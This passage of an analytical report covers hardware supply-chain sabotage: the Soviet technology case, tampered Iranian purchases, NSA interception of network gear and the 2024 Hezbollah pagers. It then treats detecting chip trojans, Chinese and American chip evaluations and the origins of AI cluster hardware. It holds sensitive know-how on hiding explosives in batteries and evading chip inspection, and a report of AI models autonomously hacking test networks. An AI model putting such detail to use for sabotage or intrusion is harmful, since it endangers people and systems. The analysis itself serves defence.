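The best-known story about the programme may be false. Thomas Reed, another former Reagan official, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. Weiss mentions turbines but not software or an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the region in 1982, said a pipeline did explode but blamed poor construction, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, though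 he had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. When the history blog Unredacted published *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* in 2013, it still hadn't received government records that might settle the question.

### Iran's nuclear purchases

Iran has bought much of its nuclear equipment on the black market, and its suppliers have included people working for the CIA. The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, belonged to the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Lake's *Operation Sabotage* says that Urs Tinner admitted in 2008 that he had been a CIA asset, and that the family sold Iran and Libya vacuum pumps that may have been part of a sabotage effort. Swiss court records support the general claim that the CIA recruited insiders to supply Iran with faulty goods, according to The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions,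 Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*. The details about the pumps are less reliable. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* says that Lake merged remarks by the institute's president with an older newspaper report.

In 2006, power supplies for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, blew up. The New York Times reported that the United States had diverted and altered them before delivery, but it named no source for this.

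A shipment of aluminium tubing is much better documented. *United States of America v. Nicholas Kaiga* (Green, 2013), the sworn complaint in the criminal case, draws on recorded calls, e-mails and shipping papers. In 2007 an Iranian businessman used a company in the United Arab Emirates to order 1,800 feet of tubing from a supplier in Illinois. The tubing was made of 7075, a very strong alloy that the United States restricts because of its nuclear uses. When an American official visited the buyer's address, he found an Iranian trading company. The supplier began to cooperate with investigators, and the government refused an export licence.

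The businessman then asked the supplier to send the order to a Belgian company run by Nicholas Kaiga, who would forward it to the businessman's front company in Malaysia. In 2011 the supplier sent a cheaper, unrestricted alloy instead, while an undercover agent handled its correspondence with the businessman. The next year he noticed that the alloy was wrong and that the tubes were 12 feet long instead of the 15 he had ordered, and he complained to the agent.

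Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a reprint of a 2015 New York Times article, presents the swap as sabotage, since the weaker tubes would have torn apart in a centrifuge. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* (2014) instead says the authorities substituted the goods to help prosecute the smugglers. That seems more likely, because a saboteur would at least have matched the length of the original tubes. Kaiga later pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 27 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newly Unsealed Federal Indictment Charges Iranian Businessman*.

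The most destructive known sabotage of Iran's purchases took place in April 2021 at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Yossi Cohen, who headed the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad at the time, said in a 2026 interview summarised by Ynet that Mossad had sold Iran centrifuge equipment with explosives already inside. Mossad controlled or had infiltrated the companies that Iran was buying from. Cohen said he personally approved the detonation.

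In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice president, described something similar. He said that Iran's atomic energy agency had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israel had hidden explosives, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. His statement would support the Israeli account if both men were describing the same event, but they may not have been. Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) translates Zarif as saying that the Iranians found the explosives, which would make it a different and failed attack.

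Zarif blamed sanctions, because they forced Iran to buy through a series of dealers instead of directly from a factory. He said an enemy who infiltrated one of the dealers could "install anything".

Iran has made other accusations that are harder to assess. In 2014 its atomic energy agency exhibited pressure sensors, pumps, centrifuge parts and other purchased equipment that it said foreign enemies had tampered with. The claim is consistent with the better-documented cases, but publicizing it also served Iran's interests during the nuclear negotiations.

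### Equipment intercepted in transit

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying, has altered equipment without needing to infiltrate a dealer. The best evidence is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It describes how the NSA and its partners intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices and took them to a secret location. Technicians there installed *beacons*, implants that later contact the NSA over the internet, then repacked the devices and sent them on to the customer.

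The NSA knew that one shipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company and expected the devices to become part of the country's internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon in the equipment contacted the agency. The NSA only learned then that Syria's mobile-phone network used the same backbone, which meant it could collect records of who called whom and where they were.

Nothing in the article suggests that the Syrian company disguised its order. Ordering openly may have made the interception easier, because the shipping papers would have identified the target.

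The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* surveys other leaked files on such operations. According to one slide from 2013, the NSA intercepted equipment ordered from a manufacturer in China for a network for classified internet phone calls. It did this at an unspecified place overseas and fitted the equipment with beacons. It also learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, which would help with later shipments. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reports signs in other NSA documents that clandestine agents in the field carried out some interceptions.

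According to American intelligence files, France's foreign intelligence service began supplying computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything that passed through them. The Americans' source had only indirect access to this information, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's account of its own work.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, most of them carried by members of Hezbollah, the armed group backed by Iran. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. A Reuters investigation, published by Dawn as *How Israel’s bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), put the toll at 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded.

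Mossad made the devices and sold them to Hezbollah, rather than intercepting another supplier's order, as two former agents explain in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. After learning that Hezbollah bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, that obtained a licence to make pagers under the Gold Apollo name. It also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with. According to the agents, she didn't know she was working for Mossad.

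Each pager's battery pack hid a sheet of about six grams of explosive between two ordinary battery cells. Beside the sheet was a strip of flammable material that served as the detonator and contained no metal. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived and found nothing. It later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, which was a result of their reduced capacity, but kept handing out the pagers until hours before the attack.

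The pack looked like a standard lithium-ion battery from the outside, but Mossad had designed it specially and no such model was on the market. Someone therefore created online shops that listed the battery and forum posts that praised it, so that a careful buyer would find a product that seemed to have customers. The salesperson kept cutting the price until Hezbollah's purchasing manager agreed. Mossad quoted high prices to deter other people who asked to buy the pager, so it knew almost exactly where every device would go.

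This is the best-documented sabotage of electronics. The explosions proved that the devices had been altered, Reuters saw photographs of a dismantled battery, and former Mossad agents have described the operation on television. The agents have an interest in making Mossad look formidable, so their more flattering details warrant caution.

### The Supermicro claim

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that agents of China's army had added tiny chips to server boards sold by the American company Supermicro while the boards were being made in China. The chips supposedly connected to each server's management controller, which would be a sensible target for an attacker, and gave China access to the servers of about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

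Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple and Amazon denied the story, and American and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro said an audit it commissioned had found no malicious chips in its hardware. Two experts named in the story also said they were sceptical. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

The claim would have been an important exception if it had been true, because the buyers were ordinary American companies with no need for fronts and the tampering would have taken place at the factory. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that such an attack was plausible but very risky for the attacker, who had safer ways to get the same result.

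### Whether middlemen raise the risk

The table leaves out the Supermicro claim and Iran's unconfirmed accusations.

| Altered goods | How they reached the buyer | Did the buyer use middlemen? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet technology purchases, 1980s | The CIA fed them into KGB channels | Yes | Weiss's own account |
| Vacuum pumps for Iran and Libya | A black-market dealer sold them | Yes | Press reports; some court records |
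| Iranian power supplies, 2006 | The US diverted them before delivery | Probably | Press reports |
| Aluminium tubes, 2011 | The supplier swapped them | Yes | Court documents |
| Natanz equipment, 2021 | Mossad sold it through fronts | Yes | Statements from both sides |
| Senegalese office equipment, 2002–04 | French intelligence supplied it | No sign of it | Second-hand intelligence report |
| Syrian network devices, 2010 or earlier | The NSA intercepted them | No sign of it | NSA article |
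| Equipment for a classified phone network, by 2013 | The NSA intercepted it | Unclear | NSA slide |
| Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, 2024 | Mossad sold them through fronts | Yes | Explosions, photographs, former agents |

Attackers worked through dealers or fronts in four of these nine cases and diverted or intercepted shipments in three. An American supplier swapped the goods in one of the remaining cases, and a French agency provided them in the other. None is a confirmed case of a circuit hidden in a chip at a leading foundry. The doctored Soviet chips come closest, but they predate TSMC, which was founded in 1987, and Weiss doesn't identify the manufacturer or say whether anyone changed the circuits.

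Six of the nine buyers used middlemen or probably did, but that count alone is weak evidence that middlemen make tampering more likely. Countries under sanctions have to buy covertly, and they also have powerful enemies. Those enemies might have sabotaged an openly placed order just as readily, as the NSA did in Syria. A fair test would compare equally hostile pairs of buyers and sellers, some dealing openly and some through middlemen, but no such data exist.

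Mossad needed a middleman to sell to Iran and Hezbollah, because neither would knowingly have bought from Israel. Extra dealers also give an attacker more chances. Suppose each dealer has a 2% chance of working for a hostile agency. The chance that at least one dealer in a chain of five does is then nearly 10%. The real probability is unknown, but CBS News quotes the non-proliferation expert Mark Fitzpatrick making the same basic point, that black-market buyers don't know exactly whom they are dealing with.

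A buyer's own front company is less dangerous because the people running it are on the buyer's side, but it can still fail if the seller sees through it. Kaiga's company did not fool the Illinois supplier, which had been cooperating with investigators for years, and because the deal was secret, the Iranian businessman had no honest party to complain to. Huawei would have been in a similar position if someone at TSMC had discovered who was behind Sophgo's order.

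Covert purchasing therefore invites sabotage, mainly when the buyer can't vet the middlemen. In the Chinese supply, this applies most to smuggled memory and smuggled Nvidia servers. Zarif's remedy of buying directly from the factory would remove the dealers but not the carriers, and American investigators have already hidden trackers in AI servers in transit. Buying from a familiar dealer isn't safe either, since Hezbollah bought its pagers from a saleswoman it had dealt with before.

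### Operations that stay secret

The public record is a biased sample, because an explosion is obvious but a spying implant may remain unknown unless somebody leaks the file. The Soviet programme was never detected, according to Weiss, and became public only because Americans talked about it. Hezbollah carried Mossad's walkie-talkies for years before they exploded. Retired officers also choose which operations to discuss. One of the former Mossad agents told CBS News that he wanted Hezbollah to feel vulnerable, and Cohen has had memoirs to promote. In JNS's *Pager operations extend to ‘every country you can imagine,’ ex-Mossad chief says*, Cohen claims that Mossad has manipulated equipment in every country one could imagine, a claim that is impossible to check.

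This bias matters most for foundries, because a hidden circuit would leave no wreckage and few people would need to know about it. If governments had carried out ten such operations and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none was known would still be about 60%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The Snowden files include successful operations that the victims had not noticed, so they partly correct for the public record's bias toward operations that were discovered. The operations that The Intercept describes from the files involve intercepted shipments, altered firmware and front companies, but no circuit planted at a foundry. But the files end in 2013, and some programmes appear only in outline. One such programme, SENTRY OWL, worked with foreign companies to make their products easier for the NSA to exploit, and those products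 could have included chips.

American intelligence agencies were unsure how common tampering was. In a secret 2009 assessment, they wrote that they lacked the access and technology to detect it reliably, and that victims were often unwilling to report it. They thought China was "probably" conducting supply-chain operations. The lack of well-documented Chinese cases may reflect how little has leaked.

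### Breaking in through the network

An attacker can get much of what tampering offers by hacking a company's computers instead. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's internal network. According to Der Spiegel's account, partly reproduced in Common Dreams (2014), the NSA copied a list of 1,400 customers, training documents for engineers, the company's e-mail archive and the secret source code of some products. The e-mail was easy to collect in bulk because Huawei sent all of it through one office in Shenzhen, where the NSA already had access.

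The NSA had been looking for links between Huawei and China's army, and the published accounts mention neither stolen chip layouts nor altered products. But the stolen source code was still useful for attacking hardware, because an attacker can search it for mistakes to exploit, as with a chip layout. This doesn't require intercepting shipments or recruiting anyone at a factory.

AI has made this kind of break-in much cheaper. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In April the best result had come from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute found could finish a 32-step attack on an easier network in three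 of ten attempts.

The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Real products can also be harder to break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested on real software and hardware, solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. An intrusion into Huawei or DeepSeek would probably cost far more than $168, but even a thousand times that amount would be less than the price of a set of masks for a doctored processor die.

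Hardware tampering can give a government access to machines that hackers can't reach remotely. According to an internal NSA presentation from 2007, the agency used supply-chain operations to get into "isolated or complex networks". If a Chinese laboratory disconnects its training cluster from the internet, remote theft becomes much harder, but a determined government has more reason to tamper with the next delivery of chips.

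## Whether tampering could be found

Someone who suspects a hidden change in a chip can photograph its circuits and compare them with the layout, compare the chip with one they trust, measure its power use and timing, or watch how it behaves in use. Photographing the circuits finds the most but destroys the chip. The other methods can leave it working, but they easily miss a dormant trojan.

| Method | What it needs | Destroys the chip? | What it can miss |
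|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing the circuits | The layout and an electron microscope | Yes | Cells that look alike |
| Comparing with a trusted chip | A chip known to be clean | Only if the inspector opens it | Changes that both chips share |
| Measuring power or timing | Measurements from clean chips | No | Changes smaller than normal variation |
| Watching the chip in use | Records of errors and network traffic | No | Anything not yet triggered |

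### The 2023 imaging experiment

A die's transistors lie beneath many layers of wiring, so inspectors often approach them from the back. They mill away most of the silicon, dissolve the rest with chemicals and photograph the underside of the standard cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures with the layout and flags working cells where the layout has only filler (blank cells that occupy unused space), as well as cells that look different from others of the same type.

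In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so an attacking team edited the layout files. In each file, it replaced four working cells with filler and changed the type of six others. Compared with the edited file, the genuine chip seemed to have four extra cells and six wrong ones. The defending team didn't know where the changes were.

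| Process | Cells | Extra cells found | Wrong cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The defenders found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip. They also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. On a 28 nm chip, one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The false alarms did little harm because one person could recheck them all in a day or two.

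The experiment assumed that the designer's original file was clean. If an intruder altered the layout on Huawei's computers, the finished chip would match the altered file. The software also took its reference picture of each cell type from the chip itself, so it probably wouldn't detect a foundry changing every cell of one type in the same way.

### Cells that look identical

In 2023 the Bochum team hoped that cleaner pictures and machine learning would catch the changes it had missed. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues caught all the missed changes in the same pictures with a simpler method. They recorded the positions of each cell's vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. Their method also produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65 nm chip.

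They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. All four chips had pairs that were almost impossible to tell apart, and on the 28 nm chip five pairs had identical via patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average pair scored 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the older processes. Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. A sharper image of the same features wouldn't distinguish them. Techniques that reveal doping might distinguish them, but using those techniques across a whole die would be expensive.

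Dorschel and colleagues changed two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small processor, which disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They simulated the altered processor but didn't manufacture it. The change would be obvious as soon as a program used memory that should have been off limits. A trojan that stayed inactive until triggered would be harder to notice in use, but it would need many more cells, so an inspector would have more to find.

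A designer can remedy this before the chip is made. Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types in the five identical pairs and produced the 28 nm design again without them. The new design took up only 0.013% more area and used only 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. Huawei could do the same for future Ascends, but not for dies that already exist.

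Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as cells shrink. Their evidence for this is weak, since they had only one cell library from each process and the three older libraries showed no steady trend.

### What changes at 7 nm

No published study appears to have repeated the imaging experiment on a 7 nm-class chip, an AI accelerator or a stack of dies. The closest study, *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, concerns layouts before manufacture. It reports an exercise in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Designers therefore can't rely on prevention alone, but the exercise didn't test whether an inspector would find a trojan afterwards.

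Microscopes can already show a chip in enough detail to look for tampering. In 2024 researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, to image a piece of a commercial 7 nm-class chip at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. The piece was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

The size of the die is the bigger problem. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would take about 15,000 hours, or 20 months, to photograph a 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 die. If the smaller cells required twice the resolution in each direction, the work would take four times as long, or nearly seven years. Ten microscopes could do that in about eight months, and equipment built for this work would be faster.

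False alarms would also be harder to deal with. At 28 nm, the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,000. At that rate, a die with a billion cells would produce roughly 245,000 false alarms, which would take one person two working years to check at a minute each. Newer image-recognition software could probably dismiss many of them, but it would have to avoid dismissing a real change.

Tampering is easier to find in an accelerator because its many cores are largely copies of one another, so software can compare them and flag any that differ. This comparison would miss a change to the shared core design, which would appear in every copy, but an inspector could find it by checking one core carefully against the layout.

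To see every die in an eight-layer stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an inspector would have to separate or grind through eight memory dies and a base die. It makes sense to start with the base die because it is the most likely place for a trojan.

### How many chips to open

Inspectors can destroy only a sample of the chips, so they need to know how large the sample should be. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction p of a large batch. One chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n chips are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is therefore:

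1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, the sample needed is about three divided by p.

A change in the masks appears in every die made from them, so the inspector has to open only one, and months spent imaging it may be worthwhile. But no clean die from those masks exists, so the inspector has to compare the die with the layout. When an attacker has altered only a few chips, clean ones are plentiful, but an altered one is hard to find.

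The chance of finding tampering then depends on who takes the sample. Suppose an attacker alters 200 Ascend chips out of a year's output of 1.5 million and sends them all to one laboratory as part of an order of 2,000. Huawei would have to open about 22,500 chips from its whole output to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. The laboratory would have to open only 29 of its own for the same chance, if it could spare them. Huawei would have no chance if the chips were altered after leaving its warehouse.

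The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the sample needed at p = 1% would double from 299 to 598. Spending several microscope-years on each of 299 dies is already impractical, so inspectors would have to use X-rays, photograph a few chosen areas, or check for substituted parts on the board.

### Tests that leave the chip working

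An owner can apply non-destructive tests to every chip, which avoids the sampling problem. One such test measures power use, since a trojan's transistors draw some power even before it is triggered. But a small trojan is hard to detect this way. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, a 400-square-millimetre die would have about 45 billion transistors. A trojan with a thousand transistors would make up one part in 45 million, while two healthy chips of the same model can differ in power use by several per cent.

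Engineers can improve their chances of finding tampering by measuring one region of the chip at a time while running a program that keeps most of the chip idle. They can also average many readings, which reduces random noise but not the permanent differences between chips.

Timing tests check for signals that arrive late. At 1.5 gigahertz, each clock cycle lasts 667 picoseconds, and one extra logic gate might delay a signal by about 10 picoseconds. An engineer can measure that delay by testing the right path, if they know how long the signal should take. A swapped cell may cause an even smaller delay because it needs no new wiring.

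Both kinds of measurement need a baseline from clean chips. If the masks were changed, that baseline would be wrong. Huawei could instead calculate the expected values from its design, but the calculation has a margin of error. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend routine electrical tests because they are cheap, though the tests can miss tampering that only a rare trigger activates.

Huawei has an unusual way to check 910C dies, since both TSMC and SMIC made them. It could run the same work on both versions and investigate any difference in the results, which should match if Huawei used the same logic in both. Pictures of the two versions would differ even without tampering, because each foundry has its own cells. Comparing results would reveal a trojan only once something had triggered it.

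Owners can also check calculations during normal use without doing all the work twice. Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. A second processor picks a random column x of zeros and ones, then calculates A(Bx) and Cx. The two results agree if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so twenty random columns would miss an error less than once in a million cases. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the twenty checks need less than 1% as much arithmetic as the original multiplication.

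The check works best on a different make of processor, because two chips made from the same masks could make the same mistake. Accelerators round their results, so the owner has to accept small differences, and a careful saboteur could keep the errors within that limit, though errors that small probably do less damage. The check can't detect theft, so the owner also has to watch the network traffic.

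None of this detects a time bomb before it goes off. An owner could run a few chips for several months before starting the rest. If the time bomb is triggered by running time, those chips would stop first. The owner would then know what to expect from the others, but not necessarily how to prevent it.

### Who has the layouts

The most thorough check is available only to companies that hold the layout, and the companies that run the chips usually don't.

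| Part | Who has the layout | Who uses the part without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend processor die | Huawei and the foundry | DeepSeek, ByteDance and other customers |
| Korean HBM | The memory maker | Huawei and its customers |
| Nvidia processor die | Nvidia and its foundry | American and Chinese AI companies |
| HBM in Nvidia chips | The memory maker | Nvidia and its customers |

Huawei can check its Ascend dies against its own layout file, whether TSMC or SMIC made them. For the TSMC dies, it should use the original file, not a copy that went through Sophgo. It can't check Samsung's memory or Nvidia's processors this way. For the memory it designs itself, it may have part of the layout, depending on how it divides the work with the unnamed manufacturer.

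Nvidia is in a similar position with its own chips. It can compare a TSMC-made die with the layout it sent, but has to rely on the memory makers to check the HBM. An American laboratory that buys Nvidia chips can't check the processor against its layout any better than a Chinese laboratory can, but it can more easily ask Nvidia for help and has less reason to suspect the answer.

A buyer without the layout can still compare chips from different sources. The H20 appears to use the same silicon design as the H100, with parts switched off. A Chinese laboratory could therefore photograph an H20 die and compare it with an H100 die sold in another country. That might reveal a change made only to chips sold to China, but not one made to every chip Nvidia sells. The same method would work for Korean memory.

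The last resort is to reconstruct the circuit from pictures and work out what each part does. A large state laboratory could do this for one suspicious region, but doing it for a whole accelerator would take far longer than checking the chip against a layout. Even then, engineers might not be able to tell a backdoor from a badly documented test function.

### China's "secure and reliable" evaluations

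A state evaluator, unlike an ordinary customer, could get the chip's layout from Huawei in confidence. China extended its official programme for evaluating computer products to AI chips in 2026, but the programme seems to deal mainly with who controls the technology.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which leads the programme, adopted a trial guide in March 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)* summarises it. The guide covered processors, operating systems and databases, from development to after-sales maintenance, and encouraged companies to apply voluntarily.

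The first AI chips passed in May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) counts nine chips from seven makers, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, both at Level I, the lowest of three levels. Certificates last three years. Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin were missing, but this doesn't mean their chips failed. Submission is voluntary, according to an unnamed source cited in Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*.

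The evaluators had published another list by 21 September, according to PR Newswire's *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* (2026), which is about Zhaoxin's KH-50000 processor. IT168's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 passed at Level II and Kunlunxin's M100 at Level I. IT168 thinks Level II is enough for sensitive uses such as government AI models.

Passing helps a company sell to the state. Tom's Hardware describes the list as effectively a purchasing catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies. This gives chipmakers a strong reason to apply, although applying is voluntary.

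The criteria include core technologies, security safeguards and whether the maker can keep supplying the product, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). IT168 adds that Level III depends on completing the key steps of design and production inside China, and on intellectual property, dependable supply and the disclosure of known risks. These are sensible questions for a supplier, and a company that answers them honestly has to reveal many of its trust points. But they mostly concern people, places and contracts, so a chip designed and made entirely in China could pass and still contain a change that a bribed engineer put in the masks.

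An earlier national standard for general-purpose processors, *Information security technology Information technology product safety and controllable evaluation indicators* (2018), makes this distinction explicit. It covers design, manufacture, packaging, testing and service, and leaves the processor's own security features and performance to other standards.

Public summaries of the newer programme don't mention opening chips or comparing dies with their layouts. The evaluators may do this without announcing it, and they could ask Huawei for the necessary files. Li's account of the Ascend 910's certificate gives only the model name, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the evaluators examined a chip with TSMC dies, SMIC dies or both.

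*Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), a separate standard from the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC), sets security requirements specifically for AI accelerators. CSAC issued it in November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026, two days after the first list of approved AI chips. As an association standard, it is normally voluntary.

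### American equivalents

The United States divides supplier checks and approval to sell AI chips to the state among several programmes, so it has no direct counterpart to a scheme that combines the two.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, is the closest to a product security test. A laboratory checks whether a product has the security functions that its documentation lists. The NSA runs the American side, and government agencies use its list of approved products when buying for national-security systems. The evaluations can be demanding, but they test the listed functions, so a product could pass every test and still have a function that nobody listed.

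The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme is closer to the Chinese evaluation because it examines suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips for the military. Accreditation reduces the risk from outsiders and unvetted staff but doesn't prove that any particular chip hasn't been tampered with. The programme is also little help to AI companies, because it doesn't cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of Nvidia's processors.

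Private data centres can use an industry programme that the Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share data-centre designs, launched in 2023. Approved outside specialists review the firmware of data-centre devices, and they can study source code that the customer never sees. This addresses part of the problem with Nvidia's closed firmware, but the silicon would still need a physical inspection. The draft SL5 standard proposes testing newly arrived accelerators, but no American law requires it.

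## What American clusters depend on

American companies design most of the chips in American AI clusters, but factories in Asia make most of the hardware. The companies that make the processors and memory are Taiwanese, Korean or American. Chinese companies supply many of the parts around the chips, including most of the optical modules that carry data between racks.

### A Blackwell rack, part by part

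Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell packages, which together contain 144 processor dies and 576 stacks of HBM. It also has 36 of Nvidia's general-purpose processors, called Grace.

| Link | Main companies | Main places | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia | United States, Israel | American |
| Processor dies | TSMC | Taiwan, Arizona | Friendly |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Friendly or American |
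| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Friendly |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Friendly |
| Circuit boards | Victory Giant, WUS, Unimicron | China, Taiwan | Partly Chinese |
| Optical modules | Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink | China, South-East Asia | Mostly Chinese |
| Power and cooling | Delta, Vertiv, Megmeet, Envicool | Taiwan, China, United States | Partly Chinese |

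Nvidia is based in California but also employs engineers in Israel, India, Taiwan and China. The Israeli teams design most of its network chips. Designers have the best chance to hide a trojan, so the security of American clusters depends more on Nvidia's own staff than on anyone else in the supply chain. In May 2025 the company denied that it was sending processor designs to China for modification.

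TSMC makes the Blackwell dies, the Grace processors and the switch chips that connect them, so one foundry could alter every important logic chip in the rack. Its role grows with Rubin, Blackwell's successor, which uses a newer generation of memory called HBM4. SK Hynix, Nvidia's largest memory supplier, used to make its own base dies but has TSMC make them for HBM4. An insider at TSMC may therefore be able to reach both the base die and the processor that reads from it.

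Taiwanese companies then assemble the servers. The management controllers on their boards usually come from ASPEED, another Taiwanese company, as they do in many Chinese servers.

### What has moved to the United States

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, on the same family of processes that Blackwell uses. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from the site. Outside estimates put the factory's capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC's total capacity in 2024 was about 17 million wafers a year, so Arizona would account for 1% to 2% of the total, though a larger share of advanced capacity.

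Production of the next processor generation, Rubin, will take longer to move to Arizona. Rubin needs a 3 nm-class process, which TSMC plans to bring into volume production at its second Arizona factory in the second half of 2027. The Rubin dies made in 2026 therefore come from Taiwan.

American packaging is further behind. When the first Arizona Blackwell wafer appeared, TSMC had no advanced packaging plant in the United States, so the wafers had to be sent across the Pacific to be made into finished chips. In January 2026 it was still seeking permits for its first such plant there. The American packaging company Amkor is building a plant nearby and plans to begin production in early 2028.

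Memory makers are on a similar schedule. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and SK Hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028. Assembly is easier to move because it needs less specialised equipment. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Hon Hai would build its AI computers in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, with production growing over the following 12 to 15 months.

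Moving a factory changes who can enter it and which government can investigate its staff, but it does less to protect the design files. If someone altered a layout on TSMC's computers in Taiwan before the company made the masks, the dies made in Arizona would contain the same change. Until American packaging plants open, Arizona dies also spend more time in transit than Taiwanese ones.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

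Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres. For these chips they do not have to trust Nvidia, but they do have to trust other companies. Broadcom, an American company, has helped Google turn its TPU designs into finished layouts, and Google has also brought in MediaTek of Taiwan. Amazon's Trainium chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary founded in Israel, with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip. TSMC makes the dies for both, and the HBM comes from the same three companies that supply Nvidia.

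Google owns its TPUs and writes their firmware, so it doesn't need to install another company's signed code on its main processor. But a laboratory that rents TPUs has to trust Google for the chip, the firmware and the building.

TPUs rely more on optics than an NVL72 does. Google groups them in blocks of 64, with copper links inside each block and optical links between blocks. In the design it published for its fourth-generation TPU, each block has 96 optical links, or 1.5 per chip. These links lead to switches that steer the light with tiny mirrors. Unlike an ordinary switch chip, which reads the address on each message, a mirror only reflects the beam, so a compromised mirror could misdirect or block traffic but not read it.

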